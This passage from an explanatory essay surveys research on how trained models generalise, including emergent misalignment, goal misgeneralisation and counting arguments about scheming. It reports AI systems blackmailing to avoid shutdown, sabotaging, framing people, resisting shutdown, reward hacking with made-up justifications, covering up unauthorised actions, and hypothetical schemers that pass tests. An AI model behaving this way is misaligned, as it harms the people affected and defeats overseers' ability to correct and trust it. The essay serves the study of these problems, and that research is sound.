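The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The model already has the lowest expected loss on these data, so any change must come from noise in the finite sample or from something other than the loss, such as regularisation. In some experiments, self-distillation still changed the model's behaviour on the test prompts.

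The result also depended on which tags the researchers used:

| Tags in training | Tag in the test | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | English |
| Spanish | English | English |
| English, French or German | Spanish | Spanish |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Some form of English |

When the tags specified three different languages, the model had to keep using the tags, and it later followed a tag that was not in its training data. Tags for three kinds of English did not have this effect, presumably because a model can ignore them and still give nearly the right answer. The pattern was fairly general, with behaviour changing much less often when the training data showed the relevant behaviour in several different forms.

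The first two rows are harder to explain. Training on English tags made the model ignore a Spanish tag, but training on Spanish tags did not make it ignore an English one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen far more English than Spanish in pretraining, but they find this explanation unsatisfying because they thought of it only after seeing the result. Other pairs of experiments were just as puzzling. A model trained on prompts that asked it to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked to, but a model trained to mention plants kept mentioning plants when the prompt asked for animals.

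Prompts with an explicit condition produced the most consistent results. One prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if a number $x$ was below 0.9, and otherwise like an academic. After training only on values below 0.9, the model wrote like a seven-year-old for higher values too. When the researchers removed the condition and told the model which style to use, training changed its behaviour much less often. They had written the conditional prompts for an earlier project, before they suspected that conditions mattered, so they could not have chosen those prompts to fit the theory.

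### Was the model simply damaged?

Xu and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the training just made the model worse at following instructions. They counted a change only if the model kept more than 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. After a reader objected that this test was too easy to pass, they also required 90 per cent of the original score on olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a test of instruction-following. Their main conclusions held, and self-distillation looked more effective than before because it damaged the model less than the other methods did.

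Two further results count against the explanation that training damaged the model's abilities in general. When training had lowered a model's scores, about ten extra examples often restored them, which suggests that the model still had the abilities. And the model's behaviour on the test prompts usually changed even when 90 per cent of the training data consisted of unrelated instruction-following examples.

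None of the explanations Xu and colleagues considered fits all their results. Regularisation might remove whatever the training prompts don't require, much as weight decay shrank the weight on an always-zero input in the earlier linear example. But then other unused abilities should have disappeared just as quickly, and they did not. Ignoring the tag might save the model some work, but nobody can tell in advance which behaviour saves work. A third possibility is that ignoring the tag helps the model predict the other model's answers slightly better, but that cannot explain the self-distillation results.

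The results also depended on the choice of the other model, the learning rate and the size of the trained model. Xu and colleagues had expected larger models to be more resistant to change, but among the Qwen models, the smaller ones changed less often. The researchers' best guess is that no short general theory exists. One team's failure to find one is weak evidence for that, especially as the team chose its experiments by hand. However, the reversals in the table rule out the simplest theories.

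This sensitivity to wording can matter in practice. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training to exploit flaws in its grader, so that it doesn't learn to do so when nobody asks. When Xu and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it substantially reduced such exploits in testing. When they wrote the same instruction as a flag set to 0 or 1, the result was no better than without inoculation, and possibly worse. Rephrasing the test prompt made the technique work again.

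### Models as mixtures of policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study a simpler picture, in which training changes how often a model uses each of its existing behaviours but leaves the behaviours themselves alone. A policy is a rule for responding to prompts. If $\pi_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, the model is

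$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts only the numbers $\eta_i$. Let $r_i$ be the average reward of policy $i$ on the training tasks and $\bar R$ the average reward of the whole mixture. Following the gradient gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

Policies that earn less than the highest reward $r^*$ eventually lose all their weight. For two policies that both earn $r^*$, the formula gives

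$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar R)$$

This is positive if policy $i$ starts with more weight and some other policy lowers the average reward. Suppose three policies have weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The logarithm of the ratio of the first two weights then grows at an initial rate of 0.12, so the first policy gains weight relative to the second even though they earn the same reward. That ratio would stay constant under the replicator equation from the section on the training procedure.

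To test the idea, Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model that mixed two policies, named Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question labelled as from distribution A or B. Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, and Bob did the reverse. Each response began with the policy's name, so the researchers could count how often the model used each one.

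They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on A questions alone, and it came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions. The two sets contained the same questions and differed only in the label, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. Training on B questions had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when A and B were two different sets of questions instead of two labels.

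In a larger version with six distributions, training on three of them led the model to refuse questions from the other three. In another version with dated questions, training on questions from 2025 did not improve performance on questions from 2026 or 2027. The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately put all these policies into the models. Their results show that a model can succeed on its training tasks and fail completely elsewhere, but not how often ordinary training produces this.

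A mixture of fixed policies cannot explain the language-tag result. Following the tag and always answering in English give the same answer to every training prompt, so they earn the same reward. If the model were a mixture of only those two policies, $r_i$ would equal $\bar R$ for both and their weights would never change. The Qwen model did change, so training must have altered the policies themselves or strengthened something the mixture leaves out. Treating a model as a mixture is most useful for prediction when the policies earn different rewards in training, and it requires knowing which policies the model contains.

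### Narrow data with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a single kind of task can make it behave badly elsewhere, although developers often hope that the rest of its behaviour will stay the same. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found this by accident when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. When asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

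The effect extends beyond bad behaviour. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that used nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. It said the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

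The bird data fit at least two behaviours equally well, because every training prompt asks for a bird. The model could adopt a nineteenth-century outlook in general, or only when asked about birds. In Bayesian terms, the choice between them depends on the prior, as it did for the unknown coefficient $c$ in the section on the training procedure. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the prior favours the general outlook because pretraining includes many texts by nineteenth-century writers and none by people who are old-fashioned only about birds. They also cite an experiment on harmful medical advice, in which fitting the data equally well required larger changes to the model's weights if the model misbehaved only on medical questions than if it misbehaved in general.

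This explanation came after the experiment, and the researchers say they have no general theory for predicting such effects. Someone who knew only the method might reasonably have expected a modern assistant to learn 208 odd facts about birds and otherwise stay the same.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that, in most cases, the better a model fits the narrow training data, the more it misbehaves elsewhere, with misalignment rising roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training loss falls. They also fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a version that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better in general. In that one case, models with similar losses misbehaved to a similar degree.

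Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which questions would bring out the misbehaviour. Their predictor used the model's internal activations from before fine-tuning and accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. But they fitted it to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so they could not have made these predictions before the fine-tuning.

Distance from the training topic also gives some guidance about how a model will generalise. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when models learned from liberal or conservative conversations, the political shift was weaker on less closely related questions but still affected other tasks.

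A model's earlier training can determine whether later fine-tuning has a side effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) fine-tuned models to express one preference, such as a love of owls, and checked for a second, such as naming the acacia as a favourite tree. The second preference never appeared when the models had only this training. It appeared in 25 to 93 per cent of responses when an earlier round of fine-tuning had linked the two, although that earlier round alone did not produce it either. A developer who inspected only the latest dataset could not have predicted the result.

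### Training that carries over

The same uncertainty affects training meant to make models safer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic had trained earlier models for safety almost entirely on ordinary conversations. The researchers concluded that this training had not covered situations like the blackmail test, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories.

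The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the test. The table gives its average rate of misbehaviour on three kinds of dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, acting well | 30 million | 15% |
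| Similar dilemmas, acting well and explaining why | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The first version of the training data showed an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, but it reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it much more. Data in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though the model did not face the dilemma itself.

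In separate automated audits of other situations, training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

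The advice data worked only after Claude had rewritten the answers to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, so the results do not show that giving advice generalises in itself while acting in dilemmas does not. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1, a difference that a forecast based only on the data's topic and format would have missed. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) adds some small-scale support for teaching reasons. In three toy experiments on models with about 4 billion parameters, training on the reason for a behaviour made the behaviour generalise better than training on examples alone.

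Developers can also influence how a model generalises from fine-tuning by changing its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values depending on the earlier documents, so the alignment data fitted more than one set of values. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining of models with 6.9 billion parameters cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

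Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which together lowered the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker effects in a model about the size of its o4-mini. Documents about AI alignment changed the model's behaviour in situations close to the material they covered. In ordinary conversations, documents about well-behaved AI and documents about badly behaved AI improved behaviour by about the same amount, and neither had a detectable effect when the model was tested as an agent. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

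The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. To test whether the benefit lasted, Anthropic used reinforcement learning tasks that targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI imitated a full production process. Training that already rewards good behaviour may be more likely to preserve it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's safety work increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly because the company wants better ways to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

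### Forecasts made before training

Even specialists still find it difficult to predict the side effects of a particular dataset. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways their contents don't suggest. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies. Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach the model business skills had made it less honest.

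Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each would produce. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because many datasets produce several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 per cent of the time.

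Random guessing is too weak a baseline for those figures. About 67 per cent of the datasets made the model resist being shut down, so someone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave that answer often. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had real skill at predicting the effects, and the researchers had a little. Forecasts for ordinary data might well be more accurate, because the search favoured datasets with unexpected effects.

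The results give some reason to think that prediction is possible. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that affected one small Qwen model, but 72 per cent of the datasets they found also had the intended effect on all five other models they tried, including one eight times as large. Among the most surprising datasets, the figure was 53 per cent. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the data, although some effects disappeared when the researchers retrained the same model on the same data.

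Developers can currently make some rough forecasts. A condition that never varies in training is likely to lose its influence, varied examples help to preserve it, and side effects tend to weaken on less related topics. But nobody can yet reliably predict which of two behaviours that fit the training data a particular model will learn from a particular dataset. Developers can steer the result, but mostly by training several versions and testing them.

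For a convincing demonstration, researchers would first publish forecasts before training. They would use the data, the starting model and the training method to estimate the probability that each of several behaviours will become more common on specified prompts. They could score the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the behaviour becomes more common and 0 if it does not. If 67 per cent of datasets produce shutdown resistance, forecasting 0.67 every time scores $0.67 \times 0.33 \approx 0.22$, so a useful method has to score below 0.22.

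No forecasting method can achieve an average score of zero if the outcome depends on the random seed. If a dataset produces the behaviour in 80 per cent of training runs, even the best possible forecast has an average score of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Researchers would therefore have to repeat each run several times before attributing a wrong forecast to the method.

The test should also include pairs of datasets that differ in one small way but produce opposite results, like the English and Spanish tags. A method that captures only the general trend will get one of each pair wrong, and random guessing will get both right only a quarter of the time. The researchers would need new pairs, because anyone can now build a method that fits the old ones.

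For alignment training, before using a new dataset, developers would have to predict which audits will show less misbehaviour and by roughly how much. They should choose the data without using those audits. Kutasov and colleagues tested many datasets on the same dilemmas, so the low rates of misbehaviour on those dilemmas partly reflect selection, and the improvement in the separate audits is better evidence. Developers should run the audits after all the model's reinforcement learning, because in OpenAI's experiment that later training outweighed the effect of the documents.

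## Whether undetermined behaviour is likely to be harmful

The support-invariance argument shows only that harmful behaviour is compatible with minimal loss. Calling harm likely requires a further claim about which models training tends to produce. Developers cannot yet predict which of two behaviours a model will learn when both fit the training data, so some researchers estimate the odds by counting the functions that fit the data. They reason that far more of these functions are unwanted than wanted, so training may tend to produce an unwanted one, but the support-invariance argument does not justify that inference.

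### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith applies a counting argument to what he considers the scariest kind of misalignment. A schemer is a model that earns high reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. It would have to know that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training episode, and conclude that high reward now will help it gain that power. A schemer could give the same outputs as a well-meaning model on every training input, in which case both would have the same training loss.

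On what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many more goals lead to scheming than to doing well without it. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, a model that isn't a schemer has to value gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself to do well. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness, because any long-term goal of this sort could give it a reason to earn high reward for now.

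Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because training may favour one kind of model even if few goals are open to that kind. Similarly, someone who prefers Mexican food may eat at a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. He gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer with high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to think that training avoids them all. Carlsmith admits that this is not very principled. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for sufficiently advanced models trained with methods like those of 2023, and says such figures come from his gut.

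### The addition problems

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who wrote *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will memorise their training data and fail on everything else. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems is

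$$19{,}999^{\,10^8 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

A function picked at random from these would get about 5,000 of the remaining problems right. The share of these functions that would get at least half of those problems right is below $10^{-184{,}000{,}000}$. Yet the trained network generalised to new problems.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2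 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

The zero-loss models $x + c\max(0, x-1)$ have the same problem. If every $c$ between −100 and 100 is equally likely, 1 per cent of the models are within 1 of the correct value at $x = 2$. If the network computes $c$ as $a^3$ and every $a$ in the corresponding range is equally likely, 22 per cent are, although the set of functions is the same.

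This is a convincing reply to the strict argument. Belrose and Pope also put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, but the addition example does not establish that. Developers notice when a network has only memorised its training problems, because it fails on held-out ones, and they change their methods, whereas a schemer would pass every such test.

Carlsmith responded that evidence of training avoiding memorisation counts against scheming only if the same bias also disfavours schemers. He doubts that it obviously does, since a schemer pursues the same goal in training and in deployment. By analogy, knowing that someone went golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses tells us little about which restaurant they chose.

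### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, whose earlier work on scheming is one of Carlsmith's sources, objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings or algorithms rather than functions. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and more of them tend to compute a simple function than a complex one. Hubinger argued that counting this way would predict that networks generalise.

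A rough calculation shows how general addition can be more common than memorisation among possible parameter settings. The calculation treats the parameters as a long string of bits. Storing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,200 bits, so roughly one string in $2^{14{,}200}$ stores them, whatever the other bits make the network do on new problems. If a general method of addition takes 1,000 bits, one string in $2^{1{,}000}$ contains it. General addition is then more common than memorisation by a factor of $2^{13{,}200}$.

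A comment under Belrose and Pope's essay applies this reasoning to goals. A specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that names a particular goal, and whatever happens to be in the unused bits then supplies a goal. Suppose that naming the intended goal takes 20 bits, that the extra reasoning a schemer needs takes $m$ bits, and that almost any goal would lead to scheming. The odds of a schemer against a well-meaning model are then

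$$2^{20 - m}$$

The answer depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. A schemer is about 1,000 times as likely if $m = 10$, but about one-thousandth as likely if $m = 30$.

Carlsmith gives some reasons to think that the intended goal takes few extra parameters to specify. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts like honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, they take at most a million parameters each on average, or one millionth of the model. A schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to work out what its trainers want. A good goal therefore needs extra parameters only to make a concept the model already has guide its actions. Carlsmith also notes that a schemer's additional reasoning may take up parameters. Both points weaken the case for schemers, but neither gives a value for $m$.

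Belrose and Pope also question whether a trained network will have a separate goal. On their view, a goal is a convenient summary of many learned habits, so counting possible goals doesn't count the possible results of training. Carlsmith agrees that the goals of real models will probably be messy, but thinks that a model capable of strategic planning could still scheme.

Belrose replied to Hubinger that the claim that more parameter settings lead to scheming is empirical and could easily be false. Counts of simple programs describe an idealised learner very unlike gradient descent. She suggested starting from the distribution of a network's initial parameters, or from the neural tangent kernel. Hubinger liked the idea but said it is hard to connect such low-level descriptions to a property like deception. He conceded that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count the settings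 that lead to scheming.

That concession leaves the counting argument without a usable probability. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* sensibly concludes that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works. In a discussion under the essay, its author gives a biological example. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows whether training produces harmlessness as easily.

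### Christiano's argument about unused computation

Another approach is to ask which harmful behaviours gradient descent could produce. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between benign failures, in which a system doesn't know how to handle a new situation and behaves erratically, and malign ones, in which it remains competent but works towards an unintended goal. Christiano argued that gradient descent makes a model intelligent only because intelligence improves its performance in training. A part of the model that does nothing on training inputs cannot have become intelligent this way, so a malign failure has to reuse computation that the model performs on those inputs.

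The extra unit in $g(x) = x + 100\max(0, x-1)$ is idle on the training data. Such units can make the output at 2 very wrong, but training has not shaped them to carry out a plan. This rules out a vast number of the functions that agree on the support, including any that needs a complicated skill training never developed.

Christiano's argument rules out much less when a model has general skills, so it is less reassuring about these models, which people worry about most, than about narrow systems. Suppose one part of a model makes plans and a smaller part sets their goal. Training exercises the planner constantly, so if the smaller part sets the wrong goal in a new situation, the planner will pursue it just as competently. Likewise, a model trained to find security flaws so that developers can fix them has most of the skills it would need to exploit them.

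Christiano also hoped that researchers could find malign failures by examining a model's computation on training data. A model that would behave badly under certain conditions must in some sense already be checking for them. This reasoning applies to a schemer that waits for an opportunity, but not to a model that always pursues the wrong goal and does well in training only because that goal happens to earn full reward. Christiano accepts that benign failures can also do serious harm when an erratic system controls something important.

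### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. Their main example was CoinRun, the video game from the section on detecting ambiguity, where they trained agents on 100,000 levels. The table describes this experiment and three similar ones:

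| Game | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Runs to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the corner |
| Maze with objects | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Chooses the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

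The CoinRun agents still picked up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and the agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the small difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and obstacles.

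Even the unintended goal is ambiguous, since an agent that always runs right might be trying to move right or to reach the end wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent kept going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

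Across random seeds, the agents consistently learned to run right rather than to find coins, apparently because running right is easier to learn. This consistency fits poorly with the strict counting argument, which treats training as a draw from a huge range of goals. The results support the worry that training can favour an unintended goal, but they suggest that the number of alternative goals has little to do with why this happens.

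### A few informative levels

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to pursue it, and more randomisation helped further. If an agent that always runs right misses about two fifths of randomly placed coins, it would lose only about 0.8 per cent of the available reward in this training set, but that was evidently enough to affect what the agents learned.

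Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. But in the maze, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Varied training data therefore help, but the amount of variety needed differs even between simple games.

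There is also a theoretical limit on what a few informative levels can guarantee. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which a share $\alpha$ of levels separates the intended goal from a substitute. If total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, the $pB$ bound for rare inputs implies that an agent pursuing the substitute everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. A training run that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average can therefore return such an agent whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

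The paper's remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that looks for levels with the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary moves the coin away from the wall. The paper proves that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best result against a perfect adversary is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under any distribution over the same set of levels. For this theorem to help, the set must include levels where the goals lead to different behaviour, and the rewards in those levels must be correct. In the experiments, current versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training, though some agents still learned the wrong goal.

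None of these agents did anything harmful, and none was a schemer. But ordinary training led them to pursue unintended goals competently, which makes Christiano's malign failures more than a theoretical possibility. We cannot infer from these examples how often an unintended goal would be dangerous.

### Evidence from language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close analogue of CoinRun. The researchers trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose by position, and the effect spread to kinds of data absent from the training set. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which the answer to every example in the prompt was A. Models gave made-up reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy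 fell by up to 36 per cent.

Other undetermined behaviour in language models has clearly been harmful. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation to emergent misalignment and cites a finding that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In their blackmail experiments, Kutasov and colleagues found harmful behaviour in situations that the safety training had not covered.

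Researchers found these examples by looking for harmful behaviour or by using data that made it likely, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often wrong generalisations are harmful. Many other cases were harmless, such as the model that answered in English despite a Spanish tag. The harm from a wrong generalisation depends on what the model can do and which rule it has learned.

### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

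Some alignment researchers expect harm for a reason that does not depend on counting, which one of them set out in 2026. General abilities help with almost any task, so even a badly designed training environment tends to make a model more capable. But good values improve performance only if the developers reward exactly the right things. If graders prefer flattery to honesty, for example, a flattering model gets a lower loss than an honest one.

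According to the argument, abilities also tend to correct themselves. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2. When it later uses a wrong logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge, the simulation fails, and the model can track down the error. If training has given a model a mixture of kindness and a desire to make people dependent on it, nothing outside the model fails in the same way. When the model reconsiders its desires, it will judge them by the values it already has.

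CoinRun fits this pattern, since the agents kept their skills but did not pursue the intended goal. In the part about flattery, however, the loss does distinguish between the two models and is lower for the wrong one, so this is not a case of underdetermination. A wider range of training inputs would not solve that problem if the same graders scored the responses.

The claim about self-correction is also too general. Abilities can fail outside the training distribution, as when models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones. A model can correct such errors only if it gets feedback, which comes too late if its first mistake is irreversible. A model's values can also be checked against an outside reference, because people can object, answer questions and retrain the model. A model that mostly wants to do what its developers intend has a reason to accept their corrections.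 Under the 2026 argument, this is possible, but only if developers first instil that desire well enough for it to govern the model's decisions.

Alignment training can also generalise widely, as it did with the advice data from Kutasov and colleagues, though OpenAI's weaker results with alignment documents suggest that it does not always do so. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect skills to carry over to new situations more often than intended goals do, but it does not show that the gap must be large or that it grows with capability.

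### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test the counting argument by varying the number of unintended goals. They would train many agents on tasks where pursuing the intended goal or any of several equally simple alternatives earns full reward, then see which goal each agent pursues when the goals conflict. If counting is a good guide, agents should learn the intended goal in about one run in ten when there are nine alternatives, and in about one in a hundred when there are 99. If the frequency hardly changes, the number of possible goals is a poor guide to which one agents learn. The main difficulty would be making the goals equally easy to learn.

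To compare capabilities with alignment, researchers would need to measure both under the same changes of situation. For example, a model might keep 90 per cent of its accuracy on new tasks but only 60 per cent of its intended behaviour. Repeating the comparison with models of different sizes would show whether the gap widens as models become more capable. Some tests should let the models discover and correct their mistakes because, according to the 2026 argument, this will improve capabilities much more than values.

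To estimate how often ordinary training leads to harm, researchers would need to choose the test situations before seeing how any model behaves in them. They would train several copies of a model with a realistic procedure and record separately how often a copy departs from the intended behaviour, how often it does so competently, and how often the result is harmful.

Scheming is much harder to rule out by testing. If 3,000 independent tests find no harmful action, the true rate in situations like those tests is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But a schemer that recognised the tests would pass all of them, so this bound would not apply to what it does when it recognises a real opportunity. Researchers would need some way to tell from a model's internal computation why it behaves well. They could check such a method by training some models to scheme and others not to, then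 asking a separate team to use it to tell them apart. Even if the team succeeded, the method might not work on a model that came to scheme without anyone intending it.
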